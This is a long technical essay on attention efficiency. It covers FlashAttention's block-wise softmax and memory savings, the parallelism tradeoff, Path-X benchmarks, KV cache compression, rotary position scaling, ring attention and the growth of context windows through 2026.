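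Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *M²RNN* that state size is also the main reason older recurrent networks model language badly. An LSTM's state is a single list of numbers, whereas Mamba2 and similar designs store a matrix. In their experiments, nonlinear networks with a list as state scored about 20 points lower on retrieval tasks than Mamba2 and another matrix-based design, Gated DeltaNet. The matrix-based designs in turn did worse than transformers.

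Many developers now put some attention layers between recurrent ones. This keeps most of the efficiency gain on long texts and recovers much of the retrieval ability that purely recurrent models lack. It also suggests that attention's clearest remaining advantage is retrieval, which is unrelated to fast training.

### The price of parallel training

A design that processes its whole input at once may be unable to solve problems that need many steps in a row. One such problem is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of swaps. A person can update the order after each swap, and so can a nonlinear recurrent network. A transformer with 30 layers has 30 steps available, whether the list has 10 swaps or 10,000.

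*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this intuition into a theorem about threshold circuits. These are networks of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if the number of 1s among its inputs is at least (or at most) some fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. These problems must also belong to a uniform version of the class, for which a simple program can generate the circuit for any input length.

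The proof assumes that every number inside the transformer has a precision of O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens. A circuit of fixed depth can then carry out the arithmetic of one layer, and a fixed number of layers still has a fixed depth. The result would fail if the numbers had unlimited precision, and earlier work had shown that such transformers can in principle compute anything a computer can. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, so the assumption is fairly realistic.

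If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, as most theorists believe, then no transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly in one pass. Transformers also can't solve the cup problem in one pass for long enough lists if TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹, which theorists also believe but haven't proved.

The theorem concerns exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs, so a large transformer may still handle all the cases that users care about. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, which is why writing out intermediate steps can get around it. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits, which they called the parallelism tradeoff. They added that the restriction might even help models learn, though they had no evidence for that.

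Recurrent networks have made a similar trade-off for speed. According to Mishra and colleagues, later theoretical work found that linear designs such as Mamba2 have the same limit as transformers. Danieli and colleagues tested single-layer models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. ParaGRU and ParaLSTM got every case right, while Mamba2 scored 51% and the transformer 53%, little better than guessing. The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because parity is in TC⁰. The results show that a small model can fail to learn a task even when the theorem doesn't rule out a solution.

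ParaRNN is both nonlinear and parallel, but it may not escape the tradeoff. Newton's method is guaranteed to converge only after as many rounds as there are tokens, and at that point it saves no time. Three rounds were enough for the restricted cells that Danieli and colleagues used, but a cell that really needed thousands of steps in a row would presumably need many more rounds. Mishra and colleagues also object that the restriction to separate numbers removes much of what makes a nonlinear network powerful, and that step-by-step processing may be faster for less restricted cells.

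Their own design, M²RNN, has a nonlinear update and a matrix state, and they don't try to parallelize it across tokens. It learned to track the order of three objects perfectly, including on sequences longer than any in training. Because it trains slowly, they also tried it in just one layer of a model whose other layers were attention and Gated DeltaNet. That single layer improved accuracy about as much as using M²RNN for all the recurrent layers, and barely slowed training.

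## What FlashAttention made possible

Attention is good at finding details in long texts, but it also needs the most computing resources on them. FlashAttention reduces the resources needed without changing the output. Its compute-equivalent gain is only about 1, because it doesn't save FLOPs. Yet Dao and colleagues credited it with the first transformers to do better than chance on Path-X and Path-256, two tests with very long inputs. Whether it deserves that credit depends on what it saves and whether other methods could have saved the same thing.

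### Why standard attention runs out of memory

A transformer layer runs several copies of attention side by side. Each copy is called a head and has its own queries, keys and values. For a text of N tokens, the standard program handles each head in three steps:

1. It multiplies every query by every key and writes the N × N table of scores to HBM.
2. It reads the scores back, turns each row into weights with softmax and writes the N × N table of weights to HBM.
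3. It reads the weights back and uses them to average the values.

In training, the program also has to keep the weights for the backward pass. With 65,536 tokens, 16 heads and 2 bytes per number, one table for each head takes

65,536² × 16 × 2 bytes ≈ 137 gigabytes

An 80-gigabyte GPU can't hold that, and it is only one of the two tables, in one layer, for one text. The queries, keys and values of the same layer take about 0.4 gigabytes if each is a list of 64 numbers, so nearly all the memory goes to the tables, which are intermediate results.

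### Computing softmax in blocks

FlashAttention never writes either table to HBM. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in on-chip SRAM, then computes, uses and discards one small part of each table at a time.

Softmax makes this difficult. Each weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over the whole row, so the program seems to need every score before it can finish any weight. Programs also subtract the row's largest score, which may be in the last block, from every score. This doesn't change the weights, but it keeps the exponentials from getting too large for the usual number formats, which can't represent e^89.

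The solution is to keep a running maximum and a running sum for each token, and to correct them when a larger score appears. Suppose a token has scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5, the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the chip can hold only two scores and their values at a time.

- The program loads the scores 1 and 3. The maximum is 3, and the sum is e^(1−3) + e^(3−3) = 0.135 + 1 = 1.135. The weighted total of the values is 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35.
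- It loads the scores 2 and 5, and the maximum rises to 5. To correct the earlier results, it multiplies them by e^(3−5), or 0.135. The sum becomes 0.154 and the total 2.89.
- It adds the new scores. The sum becomes 0.154 + e^(2−5) + e^(5−5) = 1.203, and the total becomes 2.89 + 0.050 × 30 + 1 × 40 = 44.38.
- It divides the total by the sum and gets 36.9.

An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of 0.015, 0.112, 0.041 and 0.831, and the same average of 36.9. In general, if the results so far have maximum m and sum ℓ, and a new block has maximum m′ and sum ℓ′, the update is

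m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) × ℓ′

The backward pass needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention stores only the output and the final maximum and sum for each token, then recalculates each block of weights from the queries and keys. This recalculation is why FlashAttention did more arithmetic in the GPT-2 medium test described earlier. It still finished sooner because it moved only about a ninth as much data as the standard program. For the 64 texts in that test, one full set of tables takes 2.1 gigabytes, and the standard program moved about 19 times that amount.

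### How the savings depend on length

Dao and colleagues also worked out how much data each program has to move. Let d be the length of each query, key and value, and M the amount of numbers that fit in SRAM. The keys of one head contain N × d numbers, so the program needs about N × d / M blocks. For each block it reads all the queries, which is another N × d numbers. The totals grow in proportion to these expressions:

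| Program | Data moved to and from HBM |
|---|---|
| Standard attention | N × d + N² |
| FlashAttention | N² × d² / M |

For long texts, FlashAttention should therefore move about M / d² times less data. With d = 64 and 100 kilobytes of SRAM, which holds M = 50,000 two-byte numbers, the predicted factor is about 12. The measured factor was 9, which is close for a formula that ignores constants. Dao and colleagues measured smaller speedups with d = 128, where the predicted factor drops to 3, and on Nvidia's T4, a chip with less SRAM.

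The FlashAttention paper proved that no exact method can do better than this for every size of SRAM. If SRAM could hold all N × d numbers, the formula would give N × d memory accesses, and any program needs at least that many to read its input. The proof doesn't rule out a better program for a particular chip.

Dao and colleagues also measured how running time and memory use grow with the length of the text. They used a 40-gigabyte A100, 16 texts and 8 heads:

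| Tokens | Standard time | FlashAttention time | Standard memory | FlashAttention memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.7 ms | 2.3 ms | 1.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 4,096 | 50 ms | 30 ms | 17 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 16,384 | Out of memory | 471 ms | Out of memory | 3.3 GB |
| 65,536 | Out of memory | 7,493 ms | Out of memory | 13.4 GB |

The speedup here is only about 1.6-fold. It rises to about 3.3-fold when the program also has to blank out some scores and randomly drop some weights, as developers often do in training. The standard program has to access HBM additional times for each of these steps. Compared with Nvidia's existing, carefully tuned attention program for texts of up to 512 tokens, FlashAttention was between 4% slower and 8% faster.

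FlashAttention thus cuts running time by a roughly constant factor, but the factor by which it cuts memory use grows with the length of the text. At 4,096 tokens, it needs about a twentieth of the memory that the standard program needs. If the standard program's memory use kept growing at the same rate, it would need about 4.4 terabytes at 65,536 tokens, over 300 times as much as FlashAttention. So if FlashAttention gave models a new capability, that capability probably involved long texts and came from the memory savings.

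### Better models with longer contexts

Dao and colleagues used the savings to train GPT-2 small with longer context windows. They compared it with the version trained by Megatron-LM, Nvidia's optimized training software:

| Program | Context window | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,024 tokens | 18.2 | 4.7 days |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 tokens | 18.2 | 2.7 days |
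| FlashAttention | 2,048 tokens | 17.6 | 3.0 days |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 tokens | 17.5 | 3.6 days |

With FlashAttention, a model with four times the context of the Megatron-LM baseline trained about 30% faster, and its perplexity was 0.7 lower. The lower perplexity means that the model predicts text better, but most of that gain came from the first doubling of the context window. The standard attention program can also process 4,096 tokens on the same GPU, so a developer without FlashAttention could have trained this model, though more slowly and in smaller batches. The result is therefore a performance effect of the kind that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe.

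The team also tested longer inputs on two sets of documents. One contains discharge summaries from intensive care units, which the model has to label, and the other contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, for which it has to name the articles that a country allegedly violated. The average document in each set has more than 2,000 tokens. The model was RoBERTa, an older language model that normally reads 512 tokens. The scores are F1 scores, which penalize both missing labels and wrong ones:

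| Tokens read | Medical summaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 52.8 | 72.2 |
| 1,024 | 50.7 | 74.3 |
| 2,048 | 51.7 | 77.1 |
| 4,096 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| 8,192 | 56.4 | 80.7 |
| 16,384 | 57.1 | 79.2 |

Reading more of the document usually helped, by up to 4.3 points on the medical summaries and 8.5 on the court cases. Again there was no sudden jump, and on the medical summaries the model did worse with 1,024 or 2,048 tokens than with 512. These results fit the view that a longer context window makes models gradually better at tasks they can already do to some extent.

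### Path-X and Path-256

The claim about entirely new capabilities rests on Path-X, one of the tests for models that read long inputs in *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020). Each example is a 128 × 128 pixel picture of two circles and several dashed lines, and the model has to decide whether one of the lines connects the circles. It gets the picture as a list of 16,384 pixels, so two pixels that touch vertically are 128 places apart. A model that guesses is right half the time.

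Tay and colleagues tested 11 models on Path-X, and none did better than chance, although the same models scored 67 to 77% on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. With FlashAttention, a transformer did better than chance on Path-X for the first time, scoring 61.4%. A transformer also scored 63.1% on Path-256, which uses pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, or 65,536 tokens.

The Path-256 result came from block-sparse FlashAttention, which divides the table of scores into blocks and skips most of them according to a fixed pattern. Unlike exact FlashAttention, this changes the function the model computes. Once the memory limit was gone, running time became the main obstacle, which may be why Dao and colleagues report no above-chance result for exact FlashAttention on Path-256. Suppose the training set had 100,000 pictures (an invented figure). Exact FlashAttention takes 7.5 seconds for 16 pictures on an A100,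 so a single attention layer would take 13 hours for one pass through the set and about 108 days for 200 passes. Block-sparse FlashAttention takes 0.05 seconds for the same 16 pictures, so 200 passes would take less than a day.

Path-256 is also easier than its size suggests, because its paths are relatively short. On Path-X, the block-sparse version scored only 56.0%.

Even on Path-X, Dao and colleagues changed more than the input length. They first trained the model on 64 × 64 pixel images for 200 passes through the data. They then stretched what it had learned about positions to fit the larger grid and trained it on Path-X for another 200 passes. A further 200 passes from the best version added about 4 points. Tay and colleagues had ruled out such pretraining in their benchmark, so the models that failed did not have it. Dao and colleagues' claim that the improvement came "solely from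 using a longer sequence length" is therefore too strong.

Memory wasn't the only reason for the earlier failures, either. Several of the 11 models use approximate forms of attention that need little memory. At 4,096 tokens, Linformer and Performer each used about 1 gigabyte per chip, compared with 9.5 for the standard transformer, but both still failed on Path-X. Their approximations may have discarded information that the task requires, or they may have needed better training. A fair test would give these models the same pretraining as the FlashAttention model, but Dao and colleagues don't report one.

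### Other routes to Path-X

Another kind of model had solved Path-X before FlashAttention came out. In November 2021, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré) introduced S4, which scored 88% on the task. Ré also co-wrote FlashAttention. S4 updates a state with a linear rule, like the recurrent designs in the previous section that train in parallel. During training, it computes the combined effect of all earlier inputs on each output as one large convolution, instead of processing the input step by step.

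S4 was largely an efficiency innovation. A similar earlier model could in principle connect distant inputs, but for a state of N numbers and a text of L tokens, it needed on the order of N² × L operations and N × L memory. Gu and colleagues rewrote the calculation so that both grow roughly with N + L, which made the model up to 30 times as fast and cut its memory use by a factor of up to 400. The first success on Path-X therefore came just after a large speedup, though not the one from FlashAttention. Gu and colleagues also changed the model's parameters, so speed may not explain all of the improvement. In 2022, Smith, Warrington and Linderman reached 98.5% on Path-X with a related design, described in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*.

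Later work showed that better training could help transformers far more than FlashAttention had. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, first trained models to fill in missing parts of the task's own training examples or to predict what comes next, and only then trained them on the task. They used no extra data:

| Model | Path-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer with FlashAttention (Dao and colleagues) | 61.4% |
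| Transformer of the size Tay and colleagues used, with pretraining | 88% |
| Larger transformer with rotary position embedding, no pretraining | 84.7% |
| Larger transformer with rotary position embedding and pretraining | 93.0% |

Even the transformer without pretraining scored 23 points more than the one trained by Dao and colleagues. None of these models used full attention on Path-X either. To save compute, Amos and colleagues divided each picture into four blocks of 4,096 pixels and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. That covers 10 of the 16 combinations of blocks, or about 63% of the full attention table.

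They did use FlashAttention to run their transformers, so it helped them find this out. But they list their transformers as computationally infeasible on the 65,536-pixel version of the task, where S4 reached 87.1% with pretraining. Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, also improved transformers on these tests, with hardly any extra computation, by changing attention to favour nearby tokens and smoother patterns. This suggests that ordinary transformers struggled partly because such patterns were hard for them to learn from the available examples.

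### Whether the memory limit was already gone

*Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) removed the N × N tables from memory about half a year before FlashAttention did. Removing them is FlashAttention's best claim to a new capability. Like FlashAttention, Rabe and Staats's program computes exact attention in blocks, keeps a running maximum and sum, and recalculates blocks in the backward pass. On a single TPU v3 chip, the standard program ran out of memory at 65,536 tokens, even with one head, while theirs processed 1,048,576 tokens in 45 seconds, using 256 megabytes beyond the inputs and outputs.

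After releasing their first draft, Rabe and Staats learned that Jang and colleagues had already published part of their method in 2019. Dao and colleagues trace the running softmax to a 2018 paper by Milakov and Gimelshein. Meanwhile, many researchers had been designing approximate forms of attention to save memory that exact attention didn't need to use. Rabe and Staats thought the field had overlooked the method.

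What FlashAttention added was speed. The program by Rabe and Staats ran at about the same speed as standard attention in the forward pass, and 30 to 35% slower on long texts when it also had to compute the backward pass. FlashAttention was usually two to four times as fast as standard attention on GPUs. There are several reasons for the difference:

- Rabe and Staats tried to reduce the most memory in use at any moment, whereas Dao and colleagues tried to reduce the total amount of data that moves to and from HBM.
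- FlashAttention updates a single copy of the output as it goes. The older program stores a partial result for each block and combines them at the end.
- FlashAttention uses a simplified formula in the backward pass, so it recalculates only the weights and not the partial results.

The chips also differed. Rabe and Staats suggest that standard attention already made balanced use of the TPU's arithmetic and bandwidth, so there was less to gain by reducing data movement.

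Without FlashAttention, then, developers could still have used exact attention on long texts, but it would have taken longer. This supports the price view for FlashAttention itself. That view fits the whole family of block-by-block methods less well, because a text of 65,536 tokens doesn't fit on one GPU with the standard program but does with any of these methods. Still, like the other memory limits discussed earlier, this one applied only to a single machine.

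FlashAttention still had a large practical effect. The older program saved memory but ran no faster, so developers who could already fit their texts in memory had little reason to switch. FlashAttention gave them a speedup at every common length and made longer texts possible with the same software. In 2026, Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues called it the industry standard in *LAMPAttention*. FlashAttention probably made long contexts arrive sooner, though these experiments can't show by how much.

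### Later versions

Researchers have since rewritten FlashAttention for each new generation of chips, but every version still computes attention in blocks. Dao's FlashAttention-2 (2023) divided the work better among a GPU's processors. FlashAttention-3 (2024) was designed for Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and ran more of the steps at the same time. FlashAttention-4 (2026) is for the next generation, Blackwell.

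The bottleneck has moved to softmax, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips multiply matrices twice as fast as their predecessors, but the circuits that calculate exponentials and the bandwidth of on-chip memory have improved less. FlashAttention-4 approximates many of the exponentials with polynomials, which need only multiplication and addition, and doesn't rescale its running results after every block. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) found that FlashAttention-4 ran faster than FlashAttention-3 on a simulated Blackwell chip, partly because it handles larger pieces of work at once. Much of this engineering keeps attention from falling behind faster hardware, just as other work keeps utilization steady as clusters grow.

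The remaining gains seem to be getting smaller. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) replaced the running maximum with a fixed number where possible, so the program can skip the corrections in the worked example above. Across 24 tests on a B200, a Blackwell chip, their program was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. It was 1.5% slower in the forward pass when attention blanks out later tokens, as it does in language models. *AVO* (2026), which used AI agents to search for faster attention programs, describes FlashAttention-4 as already highly optimized.

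Some researchers are now trying to make further savings by using less precise numbers. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) adapts the program to 4-bit arithmetic. Budzinskiy and colleagues calculate attention scores in 8 bits and redo only the sensitive blocks in 16. In simulations with two families of open models, redoing a minority of the blocks was enough to match the original models' performance. They had to simulate the arithmetic because no commercial chip supports it, so they report no running times. These versions are not exact in the way the original FlashAttention was, so developers have to test whether the models still work as well.

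## What else long context windows needed

GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once in 2020, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process about a million in 2024, roughly 500 times as many. By the earlier calculation, FlashAttention's 5.7-fold speedup lets a model process a text only 2.4 times as long in the same attention time. Its memory savings probably mattered more, but they came from not storing the tables of attention scores. Models with long contexts also need memory for the keys and values of every earlier token, a way to represent positions that are rare in training, and long texts to learn from.

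### Advertised windows from 2020 to 2026

The table below lists the context windows that developers advertised, alongside the methods that researchers had published since the previous row. Most of the figures up to 2024 come from *The Context Window*, a newsletter article. The figure of 32,000 tokens for the larger version of GPT-4 comes from *Combating the Memory Walls* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Figures for later models come from Google's developer page *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*.

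| Date | Model | Window in tokens | Methods published since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | Multi-query attention (2019) |
| Late 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 | Rotary position encoding, Rabe and Staats's program, FlashAttention |
| Early 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 or 32,000 | – |
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | Grouped-query attention, YaRN, ring attention, FlashAttention-2 |
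| Early 2024 | Claude 3 | 200,000 | – |
| Early 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | – |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,048,576 | Multi-head latent attention, FlashAttention-3 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | FlashAttention-4 |

Companies rarely say how their closed models work, so the last column shows which methods were public, and a given model may have used none of them.

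The largest context window doubled about every five months until early 2024. Since then, the leading companies have mostly stayed near a million tokens, though some Gemini models accept two million. Meta claims ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but *The million token models*, from the same newsletter, cites independent tests in which the model's recall got worse past one million. SoylentNews carried a 2026 report on Subquadratic, a startup that claims a 12-million-token window. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, December 2026) still gave one million as the window of leading models. The 120 million tokens in that announcement are a store from which the model retrieves relevant pieces, not a context window in the usual sense.

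### The KV cache

To generate a token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Recalculating them each time would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in memory as the KV cache. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, give a formula for its size in one layer. For a whole model and a single text, it becomes

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

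where the 2 stands for keys and values. Take a model with 80 layers and 64 heads, 128 numbers per key or value, and 2 bytes per number. For a text of 128K (131,072) tokens, the cache takes

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 131,072 × 2 bytes ≈ 344 gigabytes

A model of this shape has about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes. The cache for one user's text would need more than twice that much memory.

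FlashAttention doesn't shrink this cache. During generation, the model processes only one new query at a time, so the attention scores form a single row, and not storing them saves little memory.

The cache also makes generation slow. As the Llama 3 8B example showed, a chip can read a model's parameters once and use them for hundreds of requests, but it must read each request's keys and values separately. Zadouri and colleagues estimate that ordinary attention does about 1 FLOP per byte of cache it reads, while an H100 needs roughly 300 to stay busy. They also cite an estimate that chips' arithmetic speed grows about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold, so the imbalance is worse on newer chips.

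Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, compared the cost of serving models on H100s with windows of 256K and 16K tokens, using requests of random length up to each limit. With the larger window, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. All three are open models from Chinese developers.

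### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, keeps 64 separate queries per token in the example model but gives all the heads the same keys and values. That makes the cache 64 times smaller. Each head can still attend to different tokens, but all of them must use the same keys, which makes the model somewhat worse. The memory saving also shrinks when developers split the heads among several GPUs, because each GPU needs its own copy of the shared keys and values.

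Grouped-query attention (2023) is a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. With groups of 8, the example model has eight sets, so the cache takes 43 gigabytes and can be split evenly among up to eight GPUs. Llama 3 70B uses this design. Wu and colleagues put its cache at about 39 gigabytes, which matches the formula if they counted 128,000 tokens and used binary gigabytes.

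DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (2024) compresses the information for all heads into one list of numbers per token, the latent vector c, and caches c instead of full keys and values. Each head's key is W c, where W is a matrix, so the score for a query q is q · (W c). This equals (Wᵀ q) · c, so the program can transform the one new query instead of rebuilding thousands of old keys. A similar rearrangement avoids rebuilding the values. The rearrangement would fail if these keys also encoded each token's position in the text, so the design stores position in a small separate list.

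| Design | Numbers cached per token and layer | Cache at 128K tokens | Cache at 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each of 64 heads | 16,384 | 344 GB | 2.7 TB |
| Grouped-query, groups of 8 | 2,048 | 43 GB | 344 GB |
| Multi-head latent, without the position part | 512 | 11 GB | 86 GB |
| Multi-query | 256 | 5 GB | 43 GB |

The latent vector here is four times as long as one head's key, as in Zadouri and colleagues' description of DeepSeek's design. The latent cache is twice as large as the multi-query cache, but the chip uses the same numbers as both keys and values, so it does about twice as much arithmetic per byte. The drawback is again that every GPU needs a full copy of the cache.

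The later designs seem to lose little quality. Zadouri and colleagues trained models with 1.47 billion parameters and got a perplexity of 10.20 with grouped-query attention and 10.25 with latent attention. Their own variant of the grouped design, which uses the same numbers for the values and half of each key, reached 10.12 with about half the cache. The differences are all within about 1%, though the models are small and the team had an interest in its own designs doing well.

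### Positions the model has never seen

Attention by itself ignores word order. Without extra information, each word in "dog bites man" would get the same scores as in "man bites dog". Most open models now supply that information through rotary position encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it around the centre. In a list of d numbers, pair i of a token at position n turns by

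n × 10,000^(−2i/d) radians

*Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (Huang, Xu et al., 2023) shows why this works. If the query turns by 12 units and the key by 10, the score depends only on the difference of 2, so it reflects how far apart the two tokens are, wherever they appear in the text.

With d = 128 there are 64 pairs. The first completes a circle about every 6 tokens, and the last takes about 54,000 tokens. If developers train a model on texts of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the pairs never complete a circle in training, and the last pair never turns by more than 27 degrees. If a user then enters 32,768 tokens, the last pair turns by up to 217 degrees. The model has never learned what the angles beyond 27 degrees mean, so its output gets worse even if memory and speed are not a problem.

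One fix is to divide every position by 8, so that token 32,768 gets the angles of token 4,096. But then the first pair turns only an eighth of a radian between neighbouring tokens, which makes it harder for the model to tell the order of nearby words. YaRN, a method from 2023, leaves the fast pairs alone and slows the slow ones by the full factor of 8 and those in between by less. It also makes the attention weights slightly sharper. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes the result as a good starting point from which the model needs much less training on long texts.

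YaRN adds hardly any computation to a finished model, and no attention program could replace it, however fast. It does save training compute compared with training on long texts from the start, which is another way to get a long context window.

### Splitting one text among many GPUs

A million tokens can exceed one GPU's memory even with a small cache, especially in training, which also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. Ring attention (2023) is the best-known exact method for dividing a single text among GPUs, and the source of the "near-infinite context" in Barnett's catalogue. The GPUs form a ring, and each holds the queries, keys and values for one stretch of the text. Each GPU first computes attention within its own stretch. It then passes its keys and values to the next GPU, receives another set from the previous one, and computes attention between its queries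 and that set. After as many rounds as there are GPUs, every query has been compared with every key. The GPUs combine the partial results using the same running maximum and sum as FlashAttention.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* notes that the transfers can overlap fully with the arithmetic. For this to happen, the stretches must be long enough. For a stretch of c tokens, each head performs 4 × c² × d FLOPs per round and sends 4 × c × d bytes, or c FLOPs for every byte sent. H100s running at peak speed, joined by links that carry 50 gigabytes per second, need stretches of about 20,000 tokens to hide the transfers. A million-token text could then occupy about 50 GPUs without slowing them down. If groups of 8 heads share keys and values, the GPUs send an eighth as much data, and stretches of 2,500 tokens are enough.

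Ring attention spreads the arithmetic across GPUs but doesn't reduce it. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, reading a million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for attention and 1.5 × 10¹⁷ for everything else. One H100 at peak speed would need 27 minutes, and 50 would need about half a minute. A developer with enough GPUs could therefore make up for a fairly slow attention program.

### Long texts in training

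By the same arithmetic, training this model takes about 2.2 times as much computation per token on a 128K-token text as on a short one, and about 11 times as much on a million-token text. Developers therefore have good reason to train mostly on short texts and add a brief phase with long ones. In 2023, Huang and colleagues identified the prevalence of short training texts as a reason why models handled long inputs badly.

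Long texts are also scarce. Belcak and colleagues estimate that *War and Peace* has about 753,000 tokens, so even that novel wouldn't fill the largest windows. And unless a long text's later parts depend on its earlier ones, training on it won't teach a model to use distant information.

### How much of the window a model can use

An advertised context window describes how much text the software accepts, but the actual input limit is sometimes lower. GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000-token window includes 128,000 tokens for the answer, which leaves 922,000 for the input. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that 320,000-token requests to GPT-5.4-mini always returned errors, although the model's stated window is 400,000.

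Using a long text is also harder for a model than accepting it. Companies often report results on MRCR v2, a test in which the model must retrieve several pieces of information hidden in a long text. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) collects the developers' own figures. *CorpusQA* tests analysis and reasoning across a large collection of documents, where finding one passage isn't enough.

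| Test | Model | Score at 128K tokens | Score at 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 26.3% |
| MRCR v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% |
| MRCR v2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
| CorpusQA | GPT-5 | 82.0 | – |
| CorpusQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 50.7 |

In *CorpusQA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the best of the three models that could take a million tokens. MiniMax-M1, an open model, scored 11.6.

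The gap between the two Claude models is evidence that the usable window can grow a lot while the advertised one stays the same. Anthropic attributes the gain to improvements in the model itself. Faster attention probably doesn't explain it, because both models could process the text. But the scores may depend heavily on the settings. SoylentNews reports only 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, the next version, and 74.0% for GPT-5.5.

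In *AgentLongBench* (2026), an AI agent solves puzzles over a long series of interactions and needs every earlier clue to deduce the answer. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 points up to 2 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell below 30 at 1 million.

The difficulty of a long-context task depends on the question as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic texts at 128K tokens and made the questions harder. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models did well on the easy versions, but every model's performance dropped sharply as the difficulty rose. A single figure for a model's "usable context" therefore means little without a description of the task.

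### Doing the same work with short contexts

Belcak and colleagues question whether models need such long windows. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol long tasks in programming, research and customer service, and limited the context to between 8K and 48K tokens. Whenever the conversation approached the limit, the model wrote a summary of its progress and started again from it, a technique called compaction. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most 5 of the 22 settings.

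In a more extreme version, the model summarized after every action. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Opus's score rose from 47.2% to 51.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 87.6% to 84.3%. The context typically peaked at only 8,000 to 9,000 tokens.

For tasks with long inputs, the team stored the documents as files and let the models search them with ordinary command-line tools. Compared with putting the full text in the context, accuracy was nearly the same or higher, with gains of up to 40 points for Opus and 31 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus probably gained partly because some of the inputs didn't fit in its 200K-token window. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which accepts 1.05 million tokens, also did better when it read selectively.

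This is fairly strong evidence that a million-token window is a convenience for many practical jobs, but the evidence has limits. Belcak and colleagues point out that a summary must eventually lose information, for example if an agent has to recall every result in a long series of coin tosses, though a searchable record of the history would solve that case. *Lost in Context Compaction* studies how summaries drop side constraints, such as a user's early request never to touch a certain folder (an invented example). In *AgentLongBench*, models with added memory systems mostly did worse than the same model with the full history, because retrieving fragments broke the chain of deductions.

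The "short" contexts in these experiments are also 4 to 23 times as long as GPT-3's context window. If they are enough for most tasks, the first few doublings of window length after 2020 probably added more to what models can do than the later ones.

### Which methods were necessary

At a million tokens, one table of attention scores takes 2.2 terabytes for each head in each layer, so full attention at that length practically requires a method that never stores the table. FlashAttention is one such method, but Rabe and Staats had already used another to process a million tokens on one TPU in 2021. Google's Gemini, which had the first million-token window from a leading company, probably relied on a different program from FlashAttention, because Google trains Gemini on TPUs and Dao and colleagues wrote FlashAttention for Nvidia's GPUs.

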